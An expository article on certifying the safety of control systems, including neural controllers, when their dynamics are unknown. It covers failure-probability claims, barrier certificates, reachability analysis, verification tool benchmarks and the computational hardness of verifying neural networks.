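# Can Safety Be Certified for a System Whose Internal Dynamics Are Unknown?

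## What a safety certificate claims and what evidence it can rest on

A safety certificate is a statement, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause a specified kind of harm. Regulators set especially strict certification standards for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems with as much at stake should meet standards at least as strict.

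The evidence can come from a proof, derived from equations for how the system behaves, or from tests, in which engineers run the system many times and count the failures. A proof is only as reliable as its equations. Tests need no equations, but they cover only the situations tried and others like them. Rare failures are difficult for both methods. The number of representative tests needed to certify a small failure probability is roughly the inverse of that probability, so certifying one in a million takes around a million tests, within a small factor. With fewer tests, the certificate must rest on an assumption that those tests cannot confirm.

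Neural networks make certification harder. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from data. No programmer wrote the rule that the weights encode, so there is no design document to check it against.

### The parts of a controlled system

Automatic emergency braking, for example, uses a camera or radar to monitor the road ahead and brakes without waiting for the driver if a collision looks imminent. A US standard requires it, including pedestrian detection, on all new light vehicles, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The deadline for carmakers is September 2029, but in late November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving it to September 2031. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay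 Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the systems must intervene at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next: the car's speed, the distance to the pedestrian, which way the pedestrian is walking. The *action* is whatever the controller can choose, here the brake pressure. A *disturbance* is anything that affects the outcome without being under the controller's command, such as a wet patch, glare on the lens or a pedestrian who suddenly runs. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the present state, the action and the disturbance produce the next state. The *policy* is the rule that chooses the action from what the system observes. In symbols,

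$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $x$ the disturbance, $o$ the sensor reading, $f$ the dynamics and $\pi$ the policy.

A car's stopping distance depends on its speed, the road surface and how quickly the network detects a person. At 45 mph, about 20 metres per second, a car needs roughly 25 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. On a wet surface that allows half as much braking, it needs 50 metres. If the network takes an extra half second to detect someone in a dark coat, the car travels another 10 metres before it brakes.

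Policy and dynamics together make up the *closed loop*. Braking changes the car's state, which changes the next sensor reading, which changes the next action. Hard braking also tips the nose of the car down, so the camera points at a different piece of road. A network that does well on still photographs can therefore do badly in a moving car. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which covers systems that mix software with physical machinery, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out that a requirement such as "do not hit pedestrians" concerns the car and the pedestrians jointly, so engineers have to validate the combination.

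The *safe set* contains all the states the system is allowed to be in. For the braking system, these are the states in which the car is not touching anybody. A *run* is the sequence of states from start to finish, and it fails if it leaves the safe set at any moment. One recorded failure refutes a claim that the car never leaves the safe set.

Once the car, its policy, its surroundings and the starting state are fixed, only the disturbances can vary. Corso and colleagues therefore write the entire run as a function of the disturbances. This simplification is useful because any claim about safety becomes a claim about which disturbances lead to failure, or how often those disturbances occur.

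### Three claims that share one word

People call a system "certified" on the strength of any of these:

1. The worst-case claim: no allowed run fails.
2. The probability claim: a run fails with probability at most $p$.
3. The confidence claim: with confidence $1-\beta$, a run fails with probability at most $p$.

The literature uses the word "guarantee" fairly loosely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses one heading, "Guaranteed safety by design", for both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. For Dalrymple and colleagues, a quantitative safety guarantee can be a proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of harm or, in harder cases, an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation grows. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), by contrast, lists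 worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals as separate types.

A worst-case claim covers only the situations allowed by its assumptions. Suppose an engineer proves that a car travelling at up to 45 mph, on any surface where it can slow by at least 4 metres per second every second, always stops short of a stationary pedestrian who first comes into view 65 metres away. The proof covers every such stop, including ones nobody has ever tried, and does not depend on how common wet roads are. The guarantee would hold even if an adversary picked the worst permitted surface every time. But sheet ice does not allow that much braking, so the theorem would still be true if the car slid into somebody on ice. Dalrymple and colleagues include this condition in their definition by making the guarantee relative to a model of the world.

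The probability claim also needs a distribution, which describes how often wet roads, dark coats and running children occur. The *failure probability* $p$ is an average over that distribution, so the same car has a different $p$ in a desert town and in a rainy one. The *test distribution* gives the frequencies during testing, and the *operating distribution* gives them in real use. A value of $p$ that holds under one may not hold under the other. The value also depends on the unit, so the same car has different failure probabilities per emergency stop, per mile and per hour.

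Even when $p$ is small, some failures can be certain to exist, and the engineers may already know some of them. This is tolerable when situations arise by chance, but much less so when a person can choose them, because someone who wants the car to crash will choose a case where it fails. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* adds that probabilistic guarantees are hard to combine with traditional verification in a larger system. For example, if the proof for the rest of the car assumes that the pedestrian detector is always right, the proof doesn't hold for a detector that is nearly always right.

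We can state the probability claim outright only if we know the closed loop and the distribution well enough to calculate $p$, or at least an upper bound on it. Usually we have only a sample of runs, whose results depend partly on chance. A braking system that fails in 1% of emergency stops will get through ten stops without a failure about 90% of the time, so ten stops without a failure are poor evidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

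This is why the confidence claim carries two probabilities. Write $p_{\text{fail}}$ for the true failure probability and $\hat{p}_N$ for the bound that the testers calculate from $N$ sampled runs. The claim is then

$$\mathbb{P}^N\left[\,p_{\text{fail}} \le \hat{p}_N\,\right] \ge 1-\beta.$$

The probability inside the brackets concerns whether the stop will fail on the next run, and the one outside concerns whether the $N$ test runs happened to be a misleading sample. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) draws the same distinction for control systems with uncertain parameters. It explains that a threshold computed from random samples is itself random, so a second probability is needed to express how far to trust it. *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (2022) uses both probabilities for a system whose dynamics are unknown. The aim is to build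 a simplified model from observed behaviour such that, with high confidence, the real system has only a small probability of doing something the model does not allow for.

If a hundred teams each test the same car on fresh samples of the same traffic and calculate a bound on its failure probability at 95% confidence, their bounds may differ, but on average at least 95 will be correct. A reader of a single certificate can't tell whether its bound is one of the incorrect ones. Nor does 95% confidence mean a 95% probability that this particular car meets its bound, because calculating that probability requires a judgment, made before the tests, of how likely the car was to be safe.

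A reader can easily overlook an ordinary $\beta$ when $p$ is very small. If a manufacturer certifies at most one failure in a billion hours at 95% confidence, the procedure behind that certificate may still produce a false bound one time in twenty.

### Four states of knowledge

Which of these claims someone can honestly make depends on what they know about the system. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a survey of controllers learned from data, worst-case certificates require either known dynamics or extra conditions on how regular the certificate is. Probabilistic checks need neither, because they treat the learned controller as a *black box*: they run it and use the observed behavior as evidence, without using its inner workings. *White-box analysis* uses the equations, the code or the network's weights.

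Safety is easiest to certify when both the system's equations and its control policy are known. An example is a car that brakes fully whenever the gap ahead falls below its stopping distance plus five metres, where the car's mass is known and the road's grip stays within stated limits. Corso and colleagues note that formal verification, which means mathematical proof about such a model, can find a failure if one exists and prove that there is none otherwise. But it must consider every possible execution, so it often scales poorly to larger systems.

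A carmaker with a neural braking system, by contrast, has every weight of the network but no equation for how a child chasing a ball will move. Similarly, the developer of a language model (a network that produces text in reply to text) has all the weights but no formula for what users will type next.

Other analysts have a simulator that they can query at will. They can choose the disturbances, replay the same second of traffic as often as their resources allow, and simulate as many crashes as they like. But the simulator is also a model, so its results apply to a real road only to the extent that the simulated road resembles it, and analysts cannot determine that extent from the simulator alone.

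Some people, perhaps an insurer or a regulator, have only field records, such as a table of miles and crashes. They cannot choose which situations the system faces or rerun one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest inference from such data. If an autonomous vehicle covers a million miles safely without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating domain. They add that this could stop being true if human drivers grew used to such cars and began to drive more aggressively around them.

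Organisations often have a mixture of these. A carmaker may have the weights, a simulator and years of records, but no equations for how pedestrians behave.

"Unknown dynamics" therefore covers two kinds of ignorance. In the survey by Corso and colleagues, a system counts as a black box if its model "is not known or is too complex to explicitly reason about". The pedestrian is unknown in the first sense, since facts are missing and more observation could supply some of them. A large network is a black box in the second sense, even though no facts are missing. Anyone who has the weights can compute exactly what the network will output for any given image, but they can't work out which images, out of a number too large to go through, will make it output "don't brake" with a person in front of the car.

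According to Corso and colleagues, engineers as of 2020 could prove properties of small networks by analysing their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for this and had to go through black-box testing. OpenAI had the weights of its chatbot ChatGPT and was still surprised by it. Dalrymple and colleagues recount that users found ways around the system's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite several months of detailed evaluation.

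The remedies also differ. Missing facts about the surroundings can be measured, but understanding a network requires computation or theory. More road data may well reveal a few more failures, but it will not provide that understanding.

### How rare the failures have to be

In civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts the acceptable average probability of each such condition on the order of $10^{-9}$ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

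The figure of $10^{-9}$ per hour comes from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated the rate of severe accidents at around one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, which left $10^{-7}$ per hour for systems. They then assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred ways, and gave each an equal share. So $10^{-9}$ is the limit for a single failure condition, and the FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. The FAA applies them only to "statistically controllable" hazards, which exclude software faults for reasons discussed in "Adding prior evidence to test results". A calculated $10^{-9}$ is also not sufficient to justify a design if experience shows that the failure can occur.

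For road traffic, the natural comparison is with human drivers, and the US rate is about one death per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. The count includes pedestrians and anyone else who dies within 30 days of a crash. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02, down from 1.05 a year earlier. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025 than in the first, so the full-year rate for 2026 may be above 1.02.

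"As safe as a human driver" is a vague target because traffic death rates vary widely by state. In NHTSA's 2025 estimates, Rhode Island has 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles and New Mexico has 1.59, more than three times as many. A company that tested its cars in one state and compared them with the national average could look good or bad for reasons unrelated to its software.

The two benchmarks also use different units. At an average speed of 30 mph, the national road rate is roughly $3 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of driving, some 300 times the aviation figure. The comparison is rough because the road rate covers all road deaths, while the aviation figure covers occurrences of a single failure condition.

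At rates like these, almost every test would end without a failure even if the system missed its target by a factor of ten, so testers learn very little from each clean result. To distinguish such a system from one that meets the target, they need to run enough tests that the worse system would probably have failed at least once. The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the target rate, as "What failure-free testing shows" explains.

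## Proving safety from a known model

A lane-keeping system on a straight road is simple enough that a proof of its safety takes one line. Let $x$ be the car's offset from the centre of its lane in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. At each step the controller steers away a fifth of the offset, while wind and bumps push the car sideways by up to 10 centimetres:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1.$$

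Control theorists usually write $x$ for the state and $w$ for the disturbance, instead of the $s$ and $x$ used above. The safe set is $|x| \le 1$, which means the car is within a metre of the centre.

If the car is in the safe set now, its offset one step later is at most $0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 = 0.9$, so it is still in the safe set. The same argument applies to every later step, so a car inside the safe set can never leave it. A set with this property is called an *invariant set*. A car that starts within half a metre of the centre also always stays within half a metre, but with no margin, because $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1$ is exactly $0.5$.

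An invariant set is easy to see in a system with one variable, but nobody can spot one by eye when ten variables interact. Engineers have three main ways to find an invariant set or do without one.

### Lyapunov functions

The oldest method, due to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov in the 1890s, proves that a system settles at a target state. It uses a function $V$ of the state that behaves like stored energy. Take the car without wind, and write $f(x) = 0.8x$ for one step of the closed loop. A continuous function $V$ is a *Lyapunov function* for the target $x = 0$ if

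$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne 0, \qquad V(f(x)) < V(x) \ \text{ for } x \ne 0.$$

In words, $V$ is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. For a system that moves continuously, the last condition is that the rate of change of $V$ along the motion, $\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x)$, is negative. $V$ is like the height of a marble as it sinks to the bottom of a bowl.

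For the car, $V(x) = x^2$ works, since $V(0.8x) = 0.64x^2$. The "energy" falls by 36% per step, and a car that starts a metre off is within 11 centimetres of the centre after ten steps. The conditions involve only one step at a time, so they can be checked without computing a trajectory.

With wind, the third condition fails near the centre, because a gust can push a centred car away from it. But $|0.8x + w|$ is at most $0.8|x| + 0.1$, which is less than $|x|$ whenever $|x| > 0.5$. So anywhere in the lane outside the half-metre band, the offset still shrinks at every step, which moves the car towards the band.

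A stable system can still be unsafe. A car with heavier steering might swing across the road and back before it settles, endangering oncoming traffic. To prove safety with a Lyapunov function $V$, an engineer has to find a level $c$ such that the region $V(x) \le c$ contains every starting state and lies wholly inside the safe set. The car cannot leave that region because $V$ never increases as the car moves.

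### Barrier certificates

If safety is all we want, the target state is a distraction. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), dropped it and looked only for a boundary that no trajectory can cross. For a system that moves continuously according to $\dot{x} = f(x, d)$, where $d$ is the disturbance, a *barrier certificate* is a differentiable function $B$ with

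$$B(x) \le 0 \ \text{ on all starting states}, \qquad B(x) > 0 \ \text{ on all unsafe states},$$

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial x}(x)\, f(x,d) \le 0 \ \text{ for all states and all allowed disturbances}.$$

The expression in the last line is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. So $B$ starts at or below zero and never rises. Since $B$ is positive in every unsafe state, the system never reaches one.

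For the car, which moves in steps, the last condition becomes $B(0.8x + w) \le B(x)$. The obvious candidate, $B(x) = |x| - 1$, fails it: a gust at the centre of the lane raises $B$ from $-1$ to $-0.9$. Flattening the bottom repairs this. Take

$$B(x) = \max(|x|,\, 0.5) - 1.$$

$B$ is constant inside the half-metre band, and a car inside it can't leave. Outside the band, every step brings the car closer to the centre, so $B$ falls.

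Prajna and Jadbabaie's paper also contains a theorem that checks the rate of change of $B$ only at the boundary $B(x) = 0$, instead of requiring that $B$ never rises anywhere. This theorem is wrong as printed. Prajna's thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005), gives a counterexample. A point moves to the right at speed 1, starting at $-1$ or further left, and everything from $1$ onwards is unsafe. If $B(x) = x^3$, then $B$ is zero only at $x = 0$, where its rate of change, $3x^2$, is also zero, so the theorem's conditions hold. Yet a point starting at $-1$ reaches $1$ in two seconds. The thesis states a sound version, in which $B$ must be strictly falling at the boundary.

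The stricter demand, that $B$ never rises anywhere, makes $B$ easier to search for. If two functions satisfy it, so does any average of them, and this convexity lets a computer search efficiently when polynomials describe the system. The computer writes $B$ as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and looks for coefficients that make the expression in each condition a sum of squares. For example, $x^2 - 2xy + 2y^2$ equals $(x-y)^2 + y^2$, so it can't be negative. For polynomials of a fixed degree, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. Prajna reports that the method verified a model of a NASA life-support system with ten continuous variables and six operating modes.

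When a search for a barrier certificate fails, the system may still be safe. In one of Prajna's examples, a controller had to keep a variable below 5 despite a disturbance. The first search proved this for disturbances up to 0.005. Two later searches found better certificates for the same system, which proved it for disturbances up to 0.625 and then up to 1. Prajna also proves that, under some technical conditions, every safe continuous system has a barrier certificate, though not necessarily one simple enough to find.

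### Random disturbances and Ville's inequality

All of this assumes the worst possible gusts of wind. If there is no limit on how strong a gust can be, the worst one throws the car off the road, and safety can't be proved. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, a paper from December 2004, therefore addresses the weaker question of how likely the system is ever to reach an unsafe state.

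The conditions on $B$ change accordingly. For a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$B(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ everywhere}, \qquad B(x) \le \gamma \ \text{ on starting states}, \qquad B(x) \ge 1 \ \text{ on unsafe states},$$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t\right] \le B(x_t).$$

$B$ may now rise on an unlucky step, as long as it does not rise on average. A process with this property is a *supermartingale*. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) requires this property only at states that are not already unsafe, since no bound is needed on what happens after the system becomes unsafe.

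The conclusion is that the system ever reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $\gamma$. It follows from *Ville's inequality*, which holds for any nonnegative supermartingale $W_t$ and any $\lambda > 0$:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\sup_t W_t \ge \lambda\right] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[W_0]}{\lambda}.$$

A gambler who starts with 1 dollar, cannot borrow, and can only place bets that don't make money on average has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding 100 dollars. If the chance were any higher, the gambler could make a profit on average by playing until reaching 100 dollars and then stopping. A barrier certificate $B$ limits a system's risk in the same way. Its value is never negative, does not increase on average as the system runs, and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of $B$.

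Suppose there is no wind and the car's only disturbance is a random steering error with mean zero and a standard deviation of half the current offset. With $B(x) = x^2$, the expected value of $B$ after one step is $0.64x^2 + 0.25x^2 = 0.89x^2$, which is less than $x^2$. A car that starts within 10 centimetres of the centre has $B \le 0.01$, so the chance that it ever leaves the lane, even over an infinite drive, is at most 1%.

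That worked because the error vanishes at the centre of the lane, which is what *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) says infinite-time guarantees of this kind presuppose. Wind does not vanish there. With unbounded noise an infinite-time guarantee may be impossible, as Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, show with a system that has at least a 30% chance of failing at every step, whatever the controller does. The usual remedy is to settle for a finite number of steps $K$ and let $B$ grow by up to $c$ per step on average. Then $W_t = B(x_t) + c\,(K - t)$ is a nonnegative supermartingale, and Ville's inequality gives

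$$\mathbb{P}\left[\text{unsafe within } K \text{ steps}\right] \le B(x_0) + cK.$$

*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the same construction for a more general condition, in which the barrier also shrinks or stretches by a fixed factor at each step.

Different choices of $B$ can give very different valid bounds for the same car. Suppose the gusts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and the car starts at the centre. With $B(x) = x^2$, the growth per step is at most $c = 0.05^2 = 0.0025$, so the bound for 100 steps is 25%. With the much steeper $B(x) = e^{40(x^2 - 1)}$, the growth per step is at most about $5 \times 10^{-19}$, and the bound for 100 steps is about $5 \times 10^{-17}$.

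The two bounds depend on very different assumptions, though. The 25% bound uses only the mean and variance of the gusts, while the second assumes that they follow a normal distribution even out to twenty standard deviations. Suppose that one step in a million brings a gust of a metre and a half. The variance hardly changes, so the first bound stays at 25%. But the true chance of leaving the lane within 100 steps is now about one in ten thousand, which is about two trillion times the second bound. A record of a few thousand gusts would probably not include one this large.

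Cosner and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They replace Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which is often sharper but needs limits on the variance and on how far safety can fall below its expected value in a single step. Their guarantee holds for any noise within those limits. They compared it with 5,000 simulated runs of a two-legged robot walking round an obstacle. Using this method for the car would require justifying a single-step limit that rules out the metre-and-a-half gust.

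### Reachable sets

Instead of looking for a clever function, a computer can work out everywhere the system might go. Start with the set $R_0$ of possible starting states, and apply one step of the dynamics to all of them at once, under all allowed disturbances:

$$R_{t+1} = \{\, f(x, w) : x \in R_t,\ w \in W \,\}.$$

The system is safe up to time $T$ if none of the sets $R_0, \dots, R_T$ contains an unsafe state. If the car can start anywhere in the safe set, $R_0$ is the interval from $-1$ to $1$. The next three sets extend to 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756 on either side of zero, and later sets keep shrinking towards 0.5. Since $R_1$ lies inside $R_0$, every later set does too, so the computer can stop after one step with a proof that holds for all time. If no set lies inside an earlier one, the computer has proved safety only up to the last step it computed.

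*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* works with safety margins. Let $\ell(x) = 1 - |x|$ be the car's present distance from the edge of the safe set, which is negative outside it. Let $V_k(x)$ be the smallest margin that the worst possible gusts can bring about within the next $k$ steps. Then $V_0 = \ell$, and

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\left\{\ \ell(x),\ \min_{|w| \le 0.1} V_k(0.8x + w)\ \right\}.$$

The worst future margin is the smaller of the margin now and the worst margin possible after the next gust. For a car at the centre of the lane, repeating this calculation gives 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756, falling towards 0.5. For a car anywhere in the lane, the limit is $1 - \max(|x|, 0.5)$. This limit is the flat-bottomed barrier certificate with its sign reversed, so the calculation has produced the function we previously had to guess.

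In continuous time, the recursion turns into a partial differential equation for a value function $V(x,t)$, solved backwards from a final time $T$ at which $V(x,T) = \ell(x)$:

$$\min\left\{\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_{w}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,w),\ \ \ell(x) - V\ \right\} = 0.$$

The first term keeps $V$ constant along the worst trajectory, and the second stops $V$ from exceeding the present margin. Starting states with negative $V$ are those from which some disturbance causes a failure before $T$. If the engineers have not yet chosen a policy, they can also maximise over actions inside the first term, and the solution then gives the best result any policy could achieve against the worst disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) traces this form of the theory to the study of games in which two players steer the same system towards opposing goals.

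### What the computations cost

The standard way to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation is to store $V$ at the points of a grid. With 100 points per variable, the car's offset alone needs 100 values. Adding its heading, speed and steering angle raises this to 100 million, and ten variables would need $10^{20}$ values, which would take up about 800 million terabytes. Each extra variable multiplies the work by 100, so a faster computer helps very little. Alla, Dower and Liu (2022), in *A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability Analysis*, put the usual limit at four state variables on a standard computer, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes grids as impractical beyond five.

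Propagating sets avoids the grid, but exact reachable sets soon become too complicated to store, so software encloses them in simpler shapes such as boxes. The proof stays valid because the enclosure contains every reachable state, but it also contains states the system can never reach, and the next step propagates those as well. For example, if a square set of states turns by 45 degrees at each step, the software might draw an upright box around the turned square, then turn that box at the next step and draw another around it. The real square never grows, but the box gets about 1.4 times wider at each step, and after ten steps it is 32 times as wide as the square.

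The lane-keeping car tolerates rounding errors better, because it pulls them back towards the centre. If the software rounds each bound up by $\varepsilon$, the half-metre band settles at $0.5 + 5\varepsilon$, and the proof still works if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.1.

*Hybrid systems* combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, like a car whose emergency brake switches on. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it can reach a given state, such as an unsafe one. This holds even if every variable is a clock except for one stopwatch, which the system can pause. The journal version, *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998), explains that such a system can simulate a simple computer with two counters, entering the unsafe state when the computer's program halts.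 A method that always answered the safety question would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Henzinger and colleagues also found a class of systems for which an algorithm can always decide safety. Each variable must change at a rate within fixed limits, independently of the others, and must be reset whenever those limits change. Few vehicles belong to this class. A tool can still succeed on particular systems outside it, but no tool is guaranteed to give an answer for all of them.

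What the tools can verify in practice depends mostly on whether the dynamics are *linear*, meaning that the rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and inputs. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, has one category for linear dynamics (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*) and another for nonlinear dynamics (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). CORA, JuliaReach and DynIbex compute reachable sets, while PRoTECT searches for barrier certificates.

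| Model | Dynamics | State variables | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | Linear | 125,000 | CORA 1,193 |
| Randomly generated system | Linear | 5,000 | CORA 27 |
| Car following a planned path | Nonlinear | 10 | JuliaReach 32, CORA 152, DynIbex 573 |
| Enzyme reactions, largest starting set | Nonlinear | 7 | JuliaReach 0.9, PRoTECT 4.4, CORA 248, DynIbex 1,820 |
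| Spacecraft approaching a station | Nonlinear | 4 | CORA 37, JuliaReach 61, DynIbex 141 |

Handling 125,000 variables is impressive, but they are all temperatures at points in one block with no outside disturbance, and the question concerned only the temperature at its centre. Neither tool in the linear category reported a time for the version with a million points. The random systems are a better guide to ordinary use because the developers could not tune their software to them, but they are also strongly damped, so errors die out quickly.

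The car model is closer to what a carmaker would need. It has five variables for the car and five for its intended path, and the tools proved that the car would avoid every obstacle in one recorded traffic scenario despite bounded measurement errors and disturbances. JuliaReach's time of 32 seconds is not quite comparable with the others because its analysis treated each unknown disturbance as constant throughout the manoeuvre.

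On the enzyme model, the tools enclosed the same true set with very different precision. At the end of the run, DynIbex's enclosure for one concentration was 2.07 units wide and JuliaReach's was 0.031. PRoTECT's barrier certificate covered unlimited time, while the reachable sets covered 20 time units. On a pair of coupled oscillators, CORA's developers had to cut the starting set into 13 pieces and shrink the reachable set by hand at two points. They write that the reachable set would otherwise "explode in size".

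Each of these models has either no controller or one that fits in a line or two of algebra. A neural network controller makes each step much harder to enclose, as "Proving a neural controller safe" explains.

### The gap between the model and the car

Strictly speaking, we have proved something about the equation $x_{t+1} = 0.8x_t + w_t$. A real car has worn tyres, a camera that misjudges where the lane is, and now and then a gust stronger than anyone allowed for. Put everything that the equation leaves out into an extra term $\delta_t$, and suppose that it never exceeds some bound $e$:

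$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + w_t + \delta_t, \qquad |\delta_t| \le e.$$

From anywhere in the safe set, the next offset is at most $0.8 + 0.1 + e = 0.9 + e$, so the proof holds if $e \le 0.1$. If $e$ is larger, the proof fails, because the worst gust and the worst error together could push a car at the edge of the safe set outside it.

Starting nearer the centre does not help for long. The half-metre band widens to $0.5 + 5e$ because the controller removes only a fifth of the offset at each step, so errors accumulate. At $e = 0.1$ the band fills the safe set exactly. At $e = 0.12$, a car that starts at the centre of the lane could be outside it after eleven steps. The stronger claim, that a car within half a metre of the centre stays within half a metre, fails for any $e$ above zero.

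A simple delay can use up most of this margin. Suppose the steering responds to the car's offset one step ago. Within the safe set, the offset changes by at most 0.3 metres per step. The discrepancy is at most a fifth of that, or 0.06, so the proof still holds with 0.04 to spare. With a delay of two steps, the discrepancy could reach 0.12, and the proof no longer applies. The car might still be safe, since working directly with the delayed equation shows that a car starting from rest at the centre never strays more than about 0.54 metres. The bound $e$ allows for every error acting in the worst possible way, which is safe but can be very pessimistic. Putting the delay into the model fixes this, but only errors that somebody has thought of can be handled this way.

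The competition models also differ from the machines they describe. Althoff and colleagues include an electromechanical car brake, whose original model was too complicated for many of the tools, so the benchmark uses a simplified, linearised version. JuliaReach verified the basic version of this benchmark in a tenth of a second. Applying that result to the original model requires a bound on the difference between the two models, and applying it to a physical brake also requires a bound on the difference between the original model and the brake.

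A value for $e$ can come from physics, such as a limit on the sideways force that a tyre can produce, but that limit belongs to another model with its own assumptions about the road. It can also come from measurement. CORA can adjust a model until its reachable sets contain all the recorded behaviour, a property known as *reachset conformance*. Recordings can prove that a proposed $e$ is too small, but they can't, on their own, prove that it is large enough. If the largest error in a thousand hours of driving is 6 centimetres, then $e$ must be at least 0.06. The proof requires that the error never exceed 0.1, even on the icy bridge that the test drivers didn't cross. "Certificates built from sampled behaviour" returns to the lane-keeping car when its dynamics are unknown and only such recordings are available.

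## Proving a neural controller safe

The lane-keeping proof was short because the controller only multiplies the offset by a fixed number. When a neural network steers, the states the car can reach next depend on every output the network can give over a region of inputs. Even a small region contains too many inputs to try one at a time.

### Bounding a network over a region

Most of the networks that verifiers handle combine weighted sums with a simple function called a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. A weighted sum followed by a ReLU makes one neuron. Two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value:

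$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$. *Interval propagation* computes lower and upper bounds for each quantity in the network, layer by layer. Each ReLU receives an input between $-1$ and $1$ and outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the computed range for the sum is 0 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1. The computed interval is valid but twice as wide as it should be, because it includes the case where both neurons output 1, which would require $x$ to be $1$ and $-1$ at the same time.

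Splitting the region at zero fixes this. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the second neuron always outputs 0, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same range.

*Linear bound propagation* gets the right answer without splitting, because it keeps track of $x$. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For an input $z$ between $-1$ and $1$,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(z + 1), \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

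The two upper lines add up to $\tfrac12(x+1) + \tfrac12(-x+1) = 1$. The sum of the lower lines depends on the slope $\alpha$ chosen for each neuron. With $\alpha = 0$ for both neurons, the lower bound is 0. With $\alpha = 1$ for the first and $\alpha = 0$ for the second, it is $x$, which can be as low as $-1$.

In a large network, no choice of lines is tight everywhere, so verifiers add *branch and bound*. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole region. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, it splits the region, either directly or by whether one neuron's input is positive or negative, and bounds each part separately. It drops the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until nothing is left or it finds a real counterexample. Once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, the network is a linear formula, so the method always finishes eventually, but 300 neurons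 have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of signs.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(C - A - B)$ outputs 1 if the clause "A or B or not C" fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons per variable, combined as $\mathrm{ReLU}(A) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2A - 1)$, give zero when $A$ is 0 or 1 and a positive number in between, so requiring zero excludes the values in between. Some input makes all these quantities zero exactly when the clauses can all hold together. Deciding whether they can is the 3-SAT problem, and a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

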